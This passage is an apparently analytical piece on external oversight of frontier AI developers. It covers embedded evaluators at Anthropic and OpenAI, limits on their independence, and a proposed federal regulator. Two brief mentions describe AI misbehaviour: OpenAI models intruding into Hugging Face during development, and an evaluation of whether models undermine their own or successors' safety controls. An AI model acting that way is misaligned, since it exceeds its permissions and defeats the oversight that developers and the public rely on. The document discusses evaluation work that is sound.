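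Chalmers concedes that even with good checks on medical AI, the same few developers would still train frontier models, but argues that they would at least have to satisfy many institutions instead of capturing one regulator. That pressure could be weak, since a developer that earned 5% of its revenue from health care would lose only 2.5% of its revenue if half of all hospitals refused its models. Hospitals and insurers also have no say over a model that a company uses only for its own research.

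Someone has to be inside the company to check such models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before release, will miss dangers that arise earlier. For example, OpenAI's models intruded into Hugging Face during development. Apollo Research does such evaluations, so it has an interest in the argument, but the example supports it well.

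In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

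In September, before the team started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The last point is the most important, because METR's access depends on the company it is checking, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. Withdrawing that access would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, though less than a law would.

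OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On September 12, Sam Altman promised employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risk assessments of the company's models and practices | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
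| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope | On site, to review internal tests |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the details of the two OpenAI pilots. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes it as much more restrictive. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers can learn which systems the evaluators never saw and judge how far to trust a reassuring report.

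### A federal regulator and stronger state laws

Evaluators who can only publish their findings need someone else to act on them. Congress could create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to place its own evaluators inside AI companies and block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in force.

This would fit Amodei's comparison with banks better than either company's programme does, because the evaluators would work for the government rather than being invited by the company.

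The federal government could then control the release of the frontier model on which the cancer model depends, while California could require hospitals to keep a human override and Texas could require 90 days' notice of a withdrawal. This follows Madison's plan of having two governments check each other. This division can also let one state decide for the rest, because a developer that trains a single model for the whole country may find it cheapest to meet the strictest state's rules everywhere. That protects people in states with weak laws but overrides voters who wanted weaker rules.

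The federal half of the arrangement divides power less well. The Commerce Department issued the June order against Anthropic, and in this example it would also house the body that evaluates models and can block them. A developer that thought an order from the department was unlawful would have a strong reason not to sue, because the department could block its next model.
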